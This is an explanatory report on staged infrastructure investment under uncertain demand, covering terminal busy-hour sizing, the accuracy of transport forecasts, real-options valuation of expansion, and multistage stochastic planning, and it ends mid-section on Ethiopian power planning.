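# Phased implementation and robust decisions when capacity forecasts are uncertain

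## What is decided when capacity is built for demand that has not arrived?

Capacity planning for infrastructure means deciding how much of a facility to build, and when, before demand arrives. Roads, railways, airports, power stations, reservoirs and flood defences take years to build and stay in service for decades, so their owners must choose the size from forecasts, which are often wrong. One response is phased implementation, or staging, in which the owner builds in stages instead of committing to the full size at the start. Staging can save a great deal of money or waste it, depending largely on how much a later stage costs to add and whether anyone reassesses demand before adding it.

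### Capacity and the busy hour

An airport terminal's capacity is the most passengers it can serve in a given period at an accepted standard of service. It depends on that standard because a security hall can handle more people if passengers accept a forty-minute queue. The French Civil Aviation Technical Center, in *Airport Capacity*, therefore uses operational, sustainable and maximal capacity instead of a single figure.

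The period over which demand is measured matters even more. Beasley, Kunc and colleagues (2025) point out in *A parametric method to enhance decision-making in airport terminal development* that an airport's income depends on the number of passengers in a year, while the size and cost of its terminal depend on demand over an hour or less. Building for the busiest hour is generally uneconomic, so planners choose a somewhat less busy one, often the 30th busiest of the year, a convention they took from road engineering. The US National Academies similarly define the "design day" as a busy day that covers most periods without the expense of providing for the worst one.

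The gap between the busy hour and the average hour is large. From worldwide flight schedules for 2018, Beasley and colleagues fitted a rule of thumb for terminals with at least a million seats a year:

S = 0.03 × A^0.72

Here A is the number of seats in a year, counting departures or arrivals but not both, and S is the number in the 30th busiest hour. The rule is rough (about three in ten terminals differ from it by more than 20%) but good enough for an illustration. A terminal with 10 million departing seats a year has about 3,300 in its 30th busiest hour. If flights leave over 18 hours a day, the average hour has about 1,520. A terminal built to handle exactly its 30th busiest hour therefore runs, on average, at less than half its capacity.

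That terminal has plenty of spare capacity over the year but none at the morning peak in August. Spare capacity is capacity beyond what demand uses, and the term means little without a place and a time. Place matters because empty check-in desks do not help passengers stuck at a full security hall. The rule of thumb has an exponent below one, so twice the annual traffic implies only about 65% more seats in the busy hour. A forecast in passengers per year therefore does not convert directly into floor space.

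### Why the owner cannot simply add space when the queues grow

The size of the first terminal matters because terminals take a long time to build. For a large terminal, the lead time from deciding on a stage to having it in service runs to years of design, permits, contracts and construction, so the owner has to decide while the demand is still a forecast.

Economies of scale favour one large project because the cost per unit of capacity falls as more is built at one time. The contractor sets up once, digs one set of foundations and does not have to work around passengers. *Mathematical Model and Framework for Multi-Phase Project Optimization* (Shafahi, 2016) lists the loss of these economies first among the disadvantages of phasing, followed by the revenue that an owner forgoes when demand exceeds capacity.

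Irreversibility, by contrast, is a reason for caution before the owner signs the contract, though not afterwards. An investment is irreversible, in Shafahi's definition, if the investor cannot recover its cost after installing it. A baggage hall, for example, has almost no second use and nobody can move it to another city. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the UK finance ministry's guide to appraising public spending, excludes such sunk costs from any later appraisal because no later decision can change them.

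### Four ways to commit

Suppose the forecast calls for a terminal twice the size the airport needs on opening day. The owner can build the full size now, which captures economies of scale and leaves room for growth. If the growth does not come, the owner will have paid for space the airport does not need.

The owner can also build in stages on a fixed schedule, for example half now and half in year 10. This lowers early budgets and running costs. De Neufville, Scholtes and Wang (2006) add in *Real Options by Spreadsheet* that a later stage can use newer technology and fit the needs that users turn out to have.

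The third course is to build a first stage and expand only when a trigger is reached. A trigger is a measured value, set in advance, at which the owner must decide on the next stage or start it. In a model of a car park, de Neufville and colleagues used a very simple trigger, adding a floor when demand had exceeded capacity for two years running. Building this way gives the owner an option to expand, the ability to add a later stage without the obligation to do so. The option is seldom free. At a terminal, the owner may have to pay for stronger foundations, a reserved strip of land and a baggage tunnel longer than the first stage needs.

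Finally, the owner can wait, building nothing and managing with the old terminal. Waiting keeps the whole sum unspent and lets evidence accumulate, but passengers go without whatever the first stage would have done for them in the meantime. The owner also needs some idea of what to watch and what would end the wait, because otherwise waiting only postpones the same guess.

The calendar plan and the trigger plan differ in what happens when the forecast fails, though people often treat them as one thing because both produce a building in stages. Under a fixed calendar, the second half opens in year 10 whether the first half is crowded or empty, so the project is phased but not adaptive. Shafahi's dissertation counts the ways to complete a project whose n stages must start in order, if the owner may group neighbouring stages together. There are 2^(n−1) ways, or 128 for eight stages, and all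 of them end with the whole project built. Choosing among them is therefore a matter of scheduling, whereas an adaptive plan must also include the option of stopping after stage three if the passengers do not come.

Real plans often mix the forms. The draft *Facilities Implementation Plan* for Gateway Airport in the US lists projects by year for the first five years and without dates for years 6 to 20. Omitting the dates does not set a trigger for building, but it leaves room for one. In Santa Clara County's outline of an airport master plan, the timing of improvements depends largely on the levels of demand that trigger them. The *Forecasts Approval Instructions* of the FAA, the US aviation regulator, similarly require development to be based on actual activity at the time of building.

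### Present value and expected value

To compare plans that spend money in different years, analysts convert each future sum into its value today, which is called discounting. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026) gives the usual formula. After removing general inflation, the analyst multiplies a sum t years away by 1/(1+r)^t, where r is the annual discount rate. A plan's net present value (NPV) is its total discounted benefits minus its total discounted costs.

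The discount rate is a policy choice. The British government cut its headline rate from 3.5% to 3% in the autumn Budget (University of York, 2026), and HM Treasury revised the Green Book to match on 28 October 2026. At 3%, a pound in year 10 is worth 74.41 pence today.

In an invented example, building the terminal at full size costs £500m now. Building it in two stages costs £300m now and £250m in year 10, which is £50m more in cash because the owner loses economies of scale and pays for provision to expand. Discounted at 3%, the second stage costs only £186m, so the two-stage building has a present cost of £486m, slightly less than the single-stage one. Owners gain more by deferring a cost when the discount rate is higher. The second stage would have counted for about £9m less at the old rate of 3.5%, and a private investor who discounts at 12% would put it at roughly £80m.

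Suppose demand will either grow or stall. If it grows, the benefits over the terminal's life have a present value of £800m, provided the second half is open by year 10. If it stalls, the first half is enough for everyone and the benefits are £400m under every plan. An expected value is the sum of the possible results, each multiplied by its probability. With a 60% chance of growth, the full-size terminal has an expected NPV of 0.6 × £300m + 0.4 × (−£100m), or £140m.

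| Plan (£m, present value) | NPV if demand grows | NPV if demand stalls | Expected NPV at 60% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full size now | 300 | −100 | 140 |
| Two stages, fixed calendar | 314 | −86 | 154 |
| First stage, second only on a trigger | 314 | 100 | 228 |

Deferring the second stage by calendar is worth £14m here. Being able to leave it out is worth far more, and all of that gain comes from the future where demand stalls. The table assumes that the owner notices growth early enough to open the second stage on time, which favours the trigger plan. Opening it late would lose benefits if demand grew, but the delay would have to cost £124m before the trigger plan did no better than the calendar plan. Building everything at once could come out ahead if it saved more money. At a 60% chance of growth, the full-size terminal would have to cost less than about £410m instead of £500m.

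Planning for average demand instead of each possible level of demand gives the wrong answer, an error that de Neufville and colleagues call the "flaw of averages". Suppose a terminal can take 10 million passengers a year and demand is equally likely to be 8 million or 12 million. Average demand equals capacity, but the terminal would serve only 9 million passengers on average, because it would serve 8 million when demand is low and 10 million when demand is high. Fixed capacity limits the gain from high demand but does not reduce the loss from low demand, so an NPV computed from the average forecast is too high.

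### When nobody can supply the 60%

The last column of the table depends on a probability that somebody had to provide. Planners at an airport with years of records have a sound basis for estimating how often a Friday in July brings more than a given number of passengers, and they can treat that variation as risk with known probabilities. They have no such record for estimating whether a particular airline will move its base to another city in eight years, or whether a government will tax flights heavily.

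Deep uncertainty means that the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities or the right model. Official terms do not always distinguish it from other kinds of uncertainty. HM Treasury uses "uncertainty" for any assumption that is not fully known and "risk" for the effect of uncertainty on objectives. It concedes that assigning probabilities is often difficult and subjective. It also warns that real options analysis, the usual technique for valuing flexibility, typically needs such probabilities and can make a result look more accurate than it is.

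At a 60% chance of growth, the full-size terminal has an expected NPV of £140m. An airline that puts the chance at 10% gets minus £60m from the same table. Neither side has made an arithmetical mistake, so more arithmetic will not resolve their disagreement. A partial remedy is to calculate what HM Treasury calls a switching value, the value of an assumption at which the verdict on a plan changes. For the full-size terminal, it is a 25% chance of growth. If everyone's estimate is above 25%, they can agree that the terminal is better than building nothing without agreeing on the estimate. Here the estimates fall on both sides of 25%, so the two sides still disagree about whether it is.

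The parties can accept the trigger plan without agreeing on probabilities, because its NPV is positive in both futures and no other plan has a higher one in either. This result depends partly on the figures chosen. If the first stage had lost money when demand stalled, the parties would have been arguing about probabilities again. Still, the example suggests looking for a robust plan when probabilities are unavailable, meaning one that performs acceptably across a wide range of futures, though it may not be the best in any of them. The UK Government Actuary's Department, in *Shaping the future of uncertainty* (2026), suggests scenario analysis and stress testing as ways to examine such plans, and there are more formal methods.

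### Too much and too little

An owner can build too much capacity or too little. A shortage lasts at least as long as the lead time of the next stage, and longer if the owner is slow to acknowledge it. A surplus lasts until demand grows to fill it, which may never happen, and in the meantime someone has to heat, clean and maintain the unused space.

Building too much and building too little harm different people. The cost of excess capacity falls first on whoever financed the facility. If the owner is a private company facing competition, its shareholders and lenders bear that cost. A regulated utility may be able to recover it through customers' bills, and a public authority recovers it from taxpayers. When an airport terminal is too small, the owner loses some revenue, but most of the harm falls on passengers who queue, airlines that cannot add flights and local firms whose customers go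 elsewhere. How much capacity seems worth building can therefore depend on whose NPV the analyst calculates. HM Treasury requires public bodies to count costs to households and businesses as well as to themselves. A commercial owner has no such duty, so its own figures will tend to understate the harm caused by a shortage.

The harm from a shortage also varies by sector. Crowding at a terminal worsens gradually, and passengers can shift to a quieter hour. A flood wall that is slightly too low may fail completely in a severe flood, and an electricity system with too little generating capacity may have to cut customers off. An owner who is willing to risk building a terminal too small might reasonably refuse the same risk with a flood wall.

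Building too much is easier to see than building too little. An empty departure hall is visible to anyone, and auditors will find it in the accounts, but there is almost no record of the people who would have flown from a larger terminal. Officials who expect blame for visible waste therefore have a reason to build too little. An owner who can pass every cost on to its customers has a reason to build too much, and either may use the same forecast to justify the choice.

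## How accurate are forecasts of demand and capacity?

To check a demand forecast, a researcher needs the figure that decision-makers had when they approved the project and a count taken after it opened. The original forecast is often missing. In *Forecasts*, a doctoral thesis on transport projects in Denmark, Norway, Sweden and the UK, Nicolaisen (2012) found that agencies in all four countries rarely archived forecast documents systematically. Researchers therefore work with the projects whose documents survived, which are not a random sample.

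### Rail and road forecasts against the counts

In an early benchmark study, *How (in)accurate are demand forecasts in public works projects?* (2005), Flyvbjerg, Skamris Holm and Buhl compared first-year traffic on 210 transport projects in 14 countries, 27 of them rail and 183 road, with the forecasts available at the decision to build. Rail forecasts were too high by an average of 106% of actual traffic. Most later work uses the forecast as the base, and on that measure the same error is a 51% shortfall, or 100 passengers where 206 were forecast.

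The traffic forecast for Bangkok's Skytrain, an elevated urban railway, was 2.5 times the actual traffic. As a result, the platforms were too long for the shortened trains the owner ran, and rolling stock was parked in the depot.

Traffic forecasts were too high for some roads and too low for others. Traffic differed from forecast by more than 20% on half of the roads and by more than 40% on a quarter of them, but the errors largely cancelled out, and average traffic was 9.5% above forecast. Some British roads turned out too small because traffic exceeded the forecast. Widening a road that is already full costs much more than building the extra lanes at the start.

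Later samples look better, at least on average. Nicolaisen's 31 rail projects carried 18% fewer passengers than forecast, and 42% of them came within 20% of the forecast. For roads, *Estimating the uncertainty of traffic forecasts from their historical accuracy* (Hoque, Erhardt and colleagues, 2021) uses the largest archive, which covers 1,291 projects in the United States and Europe. Traffic was about 6% below forecast. The average error in either direction was 17%, and nine roads in ten had traffic between 38% below forecast and 37% above it. Accuracy has improved since the 1990s, when the average error was nearer 28%, according to *How reliable are traffic forecasts?* (2019), a summary of the same data by SSTI, a US transport policy group.

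Forecasts for American public transport have a worse record. Hoque (2022), in *Accuracy and Uncertainty in Traffic and Transit Ridership Forecasts*, examined 136 rail and bus projects within two years of opening and found that ridership was 25% below forecast on average.

The table puts these results side by side. The standard deviation measures how widely projects scatter around their own average.

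| Study | Projects | Average gap, actual against forecast | Scatter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flyvbjerg and colleagues | 25 rail (two outliers left out) | −51% | standard deviation 28 points |
| Flyvbjerg and colleagues | 183 road | +10% | standard deviation 44 points |
| Nicolaisen | 31 rail | −18% | standard deviation 33 points |
| Nicolaisen | 146 road | +11% | standard deviation 35 points |
| Hoque | 136 US public transport | −25% | nine in ten between −82% and +45% |
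| Hoque and colleagues | 1,291 road | −6% | nine in ten between −38% and +37% |

### Why the studies disagree

Part of the difference between the two rail averages comes from two German lines that carried far more traffic than forecast. Flyvbjerg and colleagues excluded them as outliers. Including them reduces the average shortfall from 51% to 40%.

The samples also contain different kinds of railway. The older sample drew on earlier collections of American light rail and of metros in developing countries. Many of the American forecasters had little idea how commuters would respond, because nobody had built such lines for roughly half a century. Nicolaisen's lines are newer and all in northern Europe. In that sample, newer lines came closer to forecast, and the opening year alone accounts for about a fifth of the variation in error. With only 31 lines, the true average for such projects could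 plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 31% below forecast, but even 31% is a much smaller shortfall than in the older sample.

The main difficulty with the road data is that they count many routine jobs, such as resurfacing, as projects, and traffic was unlikely to change much on those. About 90% of the 1,291 roads opened in 2003 or later. Forecasts were further off for projects that added capacity, so the 17% figure offers little reassurance to an owner planning to widen a motorway.

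The measured error also depends on when traffic is counted. If a road opens three years late, a simple comparison of forecast and count includes three years of ordinary traffic growth in the forecasting error. Nicolaisen adjusted each forecast to the year of the count, and without that adjustment the average road error was much larger. For a new railway, a count in the first months makes the forecast look worse than it was, because passengers take a while to discover the line.

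The mean and median forecast errors can also differ widely. Traffic on Nicolaisen's roads was a mean of 11% above forecast, but the median road was less than 2% above. A few roads that carried almost three times the expected traffic raised the mean, and no single road could offset one of them because traffic cannot fall more than 100% below forecast.

### Bias and spread

Forecasts can be inaccurate because of bias or spread. Bias is the average error across many forecasts, and spread is how much the errors of individual projects vary around that average. A planner who knows the bias can correct for it, but the correction does not reduce the spread.

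Cutting every rail forecast in Nicolaisen's data by 18% would remove the average error, but the errors would still vary just as widely in passenger numbers. Because the forecasts would be smaller, the standard deviation of the errors would rise from 33% of the forecast to about 40%.

Hoque's record of American public transport shows a similar pattern over time. Ridership fell short by an average of 42% for forecasts made before 2000 and 19% for those made from 2000 to 2008. Nine in ten projects in the older group ended up between 81% below forecast and 11% above, compared with 66% below to 41% above in the newer group. The range moved upwards but did not narrow. The groups contain only 39 and 30 projects, so the apparent widening may be chance, but there is no sign that forecasters became better at predicting which lines would be busy.

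An owner who removes the bias from a forecast will choose a better size for the first stage and will reject some projects altogether. The reason to keep later stages open is the spread of forecast errors. In the previous section's example of a terminal for 10 million passengers, demand was equally likely to be 8 or 12 million. The forecast of average demand was exactly right, but the owner still did not know whether to build more.

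### Why forecasts miss

Changed circumstances are the least controversial explanation. The recession that began in 2008 left fewer people driving to work, and Hoque calculates that without the extra unemployment of 2008 to 2014, road traffic would have been 1% above forecast on average instead of 6% below. That accounts for the bias, but the scatter remained after the adjustment.

Forecasters can also misread a shock after it has happened. Danish traffic fell after the oil crises of 1973 and 1979, and modellers recalibrated their models as if the decline would last. Traffic recovered in the 1980s. Over about a decade, the average error of Danish road forecasts rose from 3% to 55%, nearly all of it underestimation. A planner revising a forecast after the pandemic could also mistake a temporary change for a lasting one.

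Onck's 2025 master's thesis, *Improving Transport Demand Forecasting*, compared 2015 forecasts for the Hoekse Lijn, a Rotterdam railway converted to a metro, with smart-card records from 2020 to 2025. After a 12% correction for the pandemic, eight of the ten stations were still 9% to 40% below forecast, so the pandemic explains only part of the shortfall. But passengers travelled further than expected, and total passenger-kilometres were 18% above forecast. The station halls may therefore be too large while the trains carry more than planned, and a single accuracy figure for the line would not show both errors.

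Changed circumstances should push traffic up about as often as down, which is roughly what happens on roads. Rail forecasts were too high in more than nine cases out of ten in the 2005 sample, and Flyvbjerg and colleagues argue that chance cannot produce such a lopsided result. Rail promoters compete harder for public money than road agencies, so they have more to gain from a high forecast. The researchers also gathered explanations for the errors in 234 projects, partly from the managers responsible. "Deliberately slanted forecasts" was the second most common explanation for rail, whereas technical problems dominated for roads. This evidence is suggestive, but it relies on what people were willing to say about their own and other people's projects.

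Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*, showed that forecast errors can fall mostly in one direction without deceit. Suppose ten proposed lines would each attract 10,000 passengers a day. Forecasters predict 12,000 for five of them and 8,000 for the other five, so the forecasts are right on average. If the ministry funds only lines with a forecast above 10,000, every line it builds will fall 17% short of its forecast, even though nobody lied. More generally, forecast payoffs can be right on average across all proposals but too high on average among those selected, as long as forecasts have at least some influence on the choice.

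They then estimated the size of the effect using 461 road and rail proposals from a Swedish investment plan. They treated the listed costs and benefits as true, added random errors and picked the 100 proposals that looked best. When the errors had a standard deviation of 30%, the chosen projects' benefits were overestimated by about 15%. With a standard deviation of 50%, they were overestimated by around 30%. A stricter hurdle increases the disappointment but also raises the average quality of the projects built.

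Selection could thus account for most of the rail bias in Nicolaisen's sample, where forecasts were roughly 23% too high. An overestimate of 106% is much larger than selection produced in these simulations, although tougher competition for funds would increase the effect. Selection also does not easily explain the American record, because the bias it creates depends on how noisy the forecasts are, and that noise did not shrink when the average shortfall halved. Something else probably improved. The US Federal Transit Administration, which funds many of these projects, introduced new tools for scrutinising models in 2001. The average shortfall on projects in its grant programme then fell from 43% to 17%, but projects outside the programme improved almost as much, from 39% to 20%, so the scrutiny cannot explain all of the improvement.

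If selection were the whole story, road forecasts would be too high as well. Most older studies found them slightly too low. One likely reason is that many road models leave out induced traffic, the additional trips people make because a road has become faster. (Forecasts of traffic if nothing is built have the opposite fault, being about 7% too high in Nicolaisen's sample.)

Sincere optimism is harder to identify because deceit produces the same errors in forecasts. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, whose work Flyvbjerg and colleagues draw on, once belonged to a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. Its members, who had no funder to deceive, expected to need between 18 and 30 months. One of them, an expert in the field, then recalled that about 40% of comparable teams had never finished and that the others had taken seven to ten years. The team carried on despite this evidence and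 finished eight years later.

Traffic forecasters tend to attribute errors to the unpredictability of the future. In *Forecasting inaccuracies*, Næss, Andersen and colleagues (2015) surveyed 92 Scandinavian specialists. Just over half agreed that the impossibility of precise prediction was a main source of error, while 22% chose excessive optimism and 14% deliberate manipulation. Their answers to less accusing questions suggest that outside influence also matters. Some 41% agreed that forecasters are under pressure to match the visions of clients or superiors, and 48% that forecasts often serve to justify a decision politicians have already taken. Few forecasters may think of themselves as lying, but a client can still influence the result by supplying the growth assumptions.

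On this evidence, changed circumstances and the omission of induced traffic are enough to explain most of the error in road forecasts. Selection alone seems too weak to explain the error in the older rail forecasts, and slanted assumptions probably contributed. No study has measured how much of the error each cause accounts for, but an owner can decide how much to build without knowing this. A forecast from someone who gains from approval deserves a larger correction, whatever their motives.

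### Electricity, water and misjudged capacity

Electricity planners have also relied on old trends for too long. American electricity use grew by about 7% a year for decades before 1973, and utilities ordered power stations on the assumption that it would keep doubling every ten years. Growth slowed sharply after the oil crisis, and the utilities eventually cancelled more than a hundred nuclear reactors. More recently, US consumption stayed nearly flat for about 15 years after 2007, then began to rise again, partly because of data centres. Total US water withdrawals also departed from their trend, peaking around 1980 although the population kept growing. A forecast that multiplied population by past use per head would have been far too high.

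Planners can misjudge capacity as well as demand. In 1922 the negotiators of the Colorado River Compact relied on flow records from unusually wet years when they allotted 7.5 million acre-feet of water (about 9.3 billion cubic metres) a year to each half of the river's basin. The river's average flow has since been lower, so its reservoirs cannot reliably supply what the compact promised, even if demand forecasts are correct. Another dam would add storage but would not increase the river's flow. An owner should therefore check what limits a facility before paying for a later stage.

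### Turning old errors into a range

Flyvbjerg and colleagues recommend reference class forecasting, which starts from the record of similar projects instead of the details of the new one. The planner picks a class of past projects, works out how their results were distributed, and places the new project in that distribution. Choosing the class is difficult. Planners of a city's first metro can look at all metros, which vary widely, or only at those that resemble their own, which may be too few to reveal a pattern.

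Quantile regression is a way of using the whole archive while allowing for differences between projects. The US National Academies' *Traffic Forecasting Accuracy Assessment Research* (2020) recommends it to highway agencies. The analyst plots every past project as a point, with the forecast on the horizontal axis and the actual traffic on the vertical. Perfect forecasts would lie on the diagonal. Ordinary regression draws one line through the middle of the cloud, but quantile regression draws lines near its edges as well. Each line has the form

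actual traffic = α + β × forecast

with its own α and β. To find the line for the 95th percentile, a computer minimises the total vertical distance between the points and the line, but counts the distance of any point above the line 19 times as heavily as that of a point below it. The line therefore settles where about 5% of the points remain above. Reversing the weights gives the 5th percentile, and equal weights give the median.

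From 3,912 road segments in the 1,291 projects, Hoque obtained these lines for daily traffic, where F is the forecast:

- 5th percentile: −827 + 0.624 × F
- median: 37 + 0.941 × F
- 95th percentile: 2,940 + 1.421 × F

Based on the accuracy of past forecasts, nine in ten roads with a forecast of 30,000 vehicles a day would carry between about 17,900 and 45,600. The middle estimate is about 28,300.

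Details of the project can narrow this range. The worked example in the 2021 paper is a five-year forecast of 30,000 for an existing main road, made with a travel model when unemployment was 4%. For the lower line, the slope starts at 0.705. The analyst adds 0.030 for the five years and 0.068 for the travel model, then subtracts 0.024 for unemployment and 0.150 because the road is not a motorway, which gives 0.629. Multiplying by 30,000 and subtracting a constant of 182 gives about 18,700, which Hoque and colleagues round to 19,000. The upper line gives 36,000 and the median 26,000. The range widens to 20,000 to 39,000 for a ten-year forecast, and to 21,000 to 46,000 if that forecast is also extrapolated from past traffic counts instead of made with a travel model.

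The planner can then check whether any figure in the range would change the decision. Often none would, because roads are built in whole lanes. SSTI reports that 95% of the forecasts in the archive were accurate to within half a lane. If the same road would serve both 19,000 and 36,000 vehicles adequately, a better forecast would not improve the choice of size. If 36,000 vehicles would need another lane, the owner has a reason to price leaving room for one.

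The method assumes that forecast errors will be about as large in the future as they were in the past. It cannot account for a technology absent from the archive, and an archive of daily traffic does not give a range for the busy hour. An agency with its own records should fit its own lines to them, because the published projects come from a handful of agencies and may not resemble those it builds.

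The same method gives far wider ranges when fitted to public transport. For a light rail line serving a city centre, with a forecast of 15,000 riders on an average weekday, Hoque's fitted lines imply that actual ridership would fall between about 1,600 and 26,200 in nine cases out of ten. The exact figures are unreliable because the sample is small and several of the estimates behind them are statistically indistinguishable from zero. Even so, an owner with that forecast would be wise to ask how the line would cope with 5,000 or 25,000 riders before fixing the length of the platforms.

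## How much is it worth to be able to expand later?

An owner who delays building can learn more about demand before spending the money. In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*, studied decisions that nobody can undo, such as developing a natural area. They showed that an appraisal that replaces each uncertain benefit with its average leaves out the value of being able to learn more about what the area is worth, so it makes immediate development look better than it is. The same reasoning applies to a power station or a baggage hall, because the owner cannot get the money back.

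### A plant that can wait a year

Suppose a plant costs £100m and will be worth either £150m or £70m, depending on demand, with even odds. On average it is worth £110m, so building now has an expected NPV of £10m.

Now suppose the owner can find out within a year whether demand will be high, and builds only if it is. Half the time the owner gains £50m, and otherwise nothing. The average gain is £25m in a year's time, or about £24m today at a discount rate of 5%. Waiting is worth about £14m more than building now, because the owner avoids a £30m loss half the time, which is worth £15m, and gives up a little over £1m by receiving the gain later.

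This leaves out the benefits the plant would have provided in its first year. They matter only if demand is high, because otherwise the owner does not build. Waiting is still better unless the lost year is worth more than about £28m in today's money. That would be a lot for one year of a plant that lasts for decades, though a city about to run out of water might well lose that much.

An owner who can wait should be surer of high demand before building. If waiting is impossible, the plant is worth building when the chance of high demand is above 37.5%. If the owner can wait a year at no loss, building now is better only when the chance is above about 93%. If the lost year costs £10m, that threshold falls to about 71%. *Runway capacity expansion planning for public airports under demand uncertainty* (2025) reports the same effect for runways, where an owner who allows for the value of waiting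 expands at a higher level of demand than one who follows the NPV rule, but builds a larger expansion.

Waiting is worth nothing if the owner learns nothing that would change the decision. Suppose the plant would be worth either £120m or £100m. The average is still £110m, but even the worse result covers the cost, so the owner would build in either case. A year's delay would only reduce the expected gain from £10m to £9.5m.

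### The parking garage

An owner who builds a small first stage can learn about demand while serving some of it. De Neufville and colleagues estimated the value of this approach for a shopping centre parking garage inspired by the one at Bluewater in England.

They forecast demand for 750 spaces in the first year, rising by another 750 over the following decade and reaching 1,696 in year 20. Each occupied space brings in $10,000 a year, and each available space costs $2,000 a year to run, occupied or not. The land costs $3.6 million a year to lease. Each level holds 200 cars. In the published totals, the two lowest levels cost $16,000 a space to build, and each higher level costs 10% more than the one below. The discount rate is 12%.

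If demand follows the forecast exactly, the best garage has six levels and an NPV of $6.24 million. In 2,000 simulated futures, demand could be as much as 50% above or below the forecast, and its growth varied from year to year. The six-level garage's NPV averaged only $2.87 million across these futures, slightly less than a five-level garage's.

The flexible design for the parking garage starts with four levels but has footings and columns strong enough to carry more, which adds 5% to the initial construction cost. The owner adds a level whenever demand has exceeded capacity for two years running. In one simulated future, demand is 1,055 spaces in year 1 and 1,141 in year 2, against a capacity of 800. The owner pays $4.26 million for a fifth level in year 2 and opens it in year 3. By year 20, the garage has nine levels and 1,800 spaces.

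| Design | Initial construction cost ($m) | Average NPV ($m) |
|---|---|---|
| Six levels, fixed | 22.74 | 2.87 |
| Five levels, fixed | 18.05 | 2.94 |
| Four levels with strong columns | 14.48 | 5.12 |

### Why the average forecast misleads

The six-level garage loses more than half its apparent value to the flaw of averages, as the terminal for 10 million passengers did. Its 1,200 spaces put a ceiling on revenue, while the lease and running costs stay at $6 million a year however few cars arrive. In symbols, with demand D and capacity K,

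average of min(D, K) ≤ min(average of D, K)

An option has the opposite payoff pattern because its owner can decline to use it, which limits the loss but not the gain. If the plant in the earlier example were certain to be worth its average of £110m, the right to wait a year would be worth £9.5m. With the real spread of outcomes, that right is worth about £24m. An appraisal based on one central forecast therefore overvalues fixed capacity and undervalues the option to expand, and both errors favour building too much at the start.

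### Starting smaller or being able to grow?

De Neufville and colleagues put the value of flexibility at $2.25 million, the difference between $5.12 million and $2.87 million. But the lower figure is for a six-level garage designed as if the forecast were certain. Allowing for uncertainty and building five fixed levels instead gains $0.07 million of that difference. The other $2.18 million comes from switching to the flexible design.

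That switch changes two things, because the flexible garage also starts one level smaller. The published table has no average for a four-level garage on ordinary columns, so we can't calculate exactly how much of the gain comes from each change. But if five levels is the best fixed size, as the comparison implies, four fixed levels cannot average more than $2.94 million. Being able to expand must then add at least $2.18 million to a four-level garage, even after the owner has paid for the stronger columns.

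The flexible garage probably limits losses mostly because it starts smaller, since an owner with empty spaces has little use for an option to add more. Near the bottom of the simulated range, it loses $12.62 million, while the six-level garage loses $24.68 million. A small fixed garage would also avoid the largest losses, but it could never make much money. With the option to expand, the flexible garage makes $14.80 million near the top of the range, slightly more than the six-level garage's $13.78 million.

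The gain of $2.18 million is 74% of the five-level garage's average NPV but only about 12% of its construction cost. NPV is often a small difference between large sums, so a modest gain can be a large percentage of it.

### Valuing the option as a financial one

The garage calculation is a simple form of real options valuation, which treats the right to expand, defer or abandon a project much like an option to buy or sell shares. Trigeorgis, in *Real Options*, splits the value of a project into two parts:

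expanded NPV = static NPV + value of the options

The static NPV assumes that the owner carries out the original plan whatever happens. An option to expand adds max(xV − I, 0), where V is the value of the original project, x is the proportion by which the owner could enlarge it, and I is the cost of doing so. If the extra capacity would be worth less than it costs, the owner doesn't build it and this term is zero.

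Choosing a discount rate is difficult because flexibility changes how risky the project is. In Trigeorgis's example, an oil project costs $104 million and in a year will be worth $180 million or $60 million, with even odds. At the 20% return that investors require for this risk, it is worth $100 million today, so its static NPV is minus $4 million. But the company has a lease that lets it wait a year. The cost would rise by then to $112.3 million, in line with the 8% interest rate, so the company would gain $67.7 million if the oil price went up and would walk away if it went down.

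An investor could match the lease's payoff in the stock market if some share rose and fell in step with the project. Buying $56.4 million of that share and borrowing $31.3 million at 8% would leave $67.7 million in the good case and nothing in the bad one. The investor would have to put in about $25.1 million, so the lease is worth that much. Discounting the average gain at 20% would give $28.2 million, which is too high because the lease is riskier than the project.

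No stock's price moves in step with demand for a single garage, let alone a public road. De Neufville and colleagues therefore prefer the spreadsheet, which engineers can follow and which shows the whole range of results. The drawback of this simpler method is that they apply the same 12% discount rate to both designs, although their risks differ.

### Many facilities at once

A garage can grow in only one way, but a network has many links that could be enlarged, and the value of enlarging one depends on what happens to the others. Widening a bridge helps little if the roads on either side stay narrow, and a new power line may make another one unnecessary. Valuing each option separately and adding up the results can therefore give the wrong total.

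Multistage stochastic programming chooses all the expansions together. The planner arranges the possible futures as a tree that branches whenever new information arrives. At each branching point the planner decides what to add, knowing the path so far but not which branch comes next. A computer looks for the set of decisions that minimises

cost now + average of [cost at stage 2 + average of (cost at stage 3 + …)]

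while keeping the flow on every link within its capacity. Two futures that have been identical so far must lead to the same decision, since otherwise the plan would rely on information nobody has yet. The simpler two-stage version fixes the investments at the start and lets only day-to-day operation respond to events.

The tree of possible futures soon becomes very large. In *Flexible and Reliable Network Design for Emerging Transportation Services*, Kawase, Satsukawa and Seo (2026) planned capacity for shared self-driving cars on a Midtown Manhattan network of 19 junctions and 64 links. Thirty possibilities at each of nine stages gave about 20 trillion futures. They used stochastic dual dynamic programming, which avoids listing them all. The computer simulates a sample of futures under a trial plan, then works backwards from the last stage to estimate how much an extra unit of capacity would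 reduce later costs. It uses these estimates to revise the plan, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing much.

Kawase and colleagues found that staged designs had lower average costs and less severe bad outcomes than single-stage designs at every level of uncertainty they tested. The advantage was larger when demand growth was harder to predict. The staged networks also ended up with more capacity, which the researchers attribute to the maintenance saved by adding it later.

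The method can still fail on very large systems. *Machine Learning-Enabled Large-Scale Capacity Expansion Planning under Uncertainty* (2026) treats full multistage models of a large power system as intractable and fixes all investments, including later ones, at the start.

### How large are the gains?

*Optimal power expansion planning under uncertainty in sub-Saharan Africa* (Abate, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied the multistage method to Ethiopia's power stations from 2025 to 2050. The model leaves out transmission lines but includes uncertain demand, uncertain river flows and construction times of up to five years. An adaptive plan cost $16.83 billion to build and run, against $13.17 billion for a fixed plan designed for average conditions. But the adaptive plan reduced unmet demand from 78.09 terawatt-hours (between 5% and 6% of all the demand forecast for the period) to 0.04.

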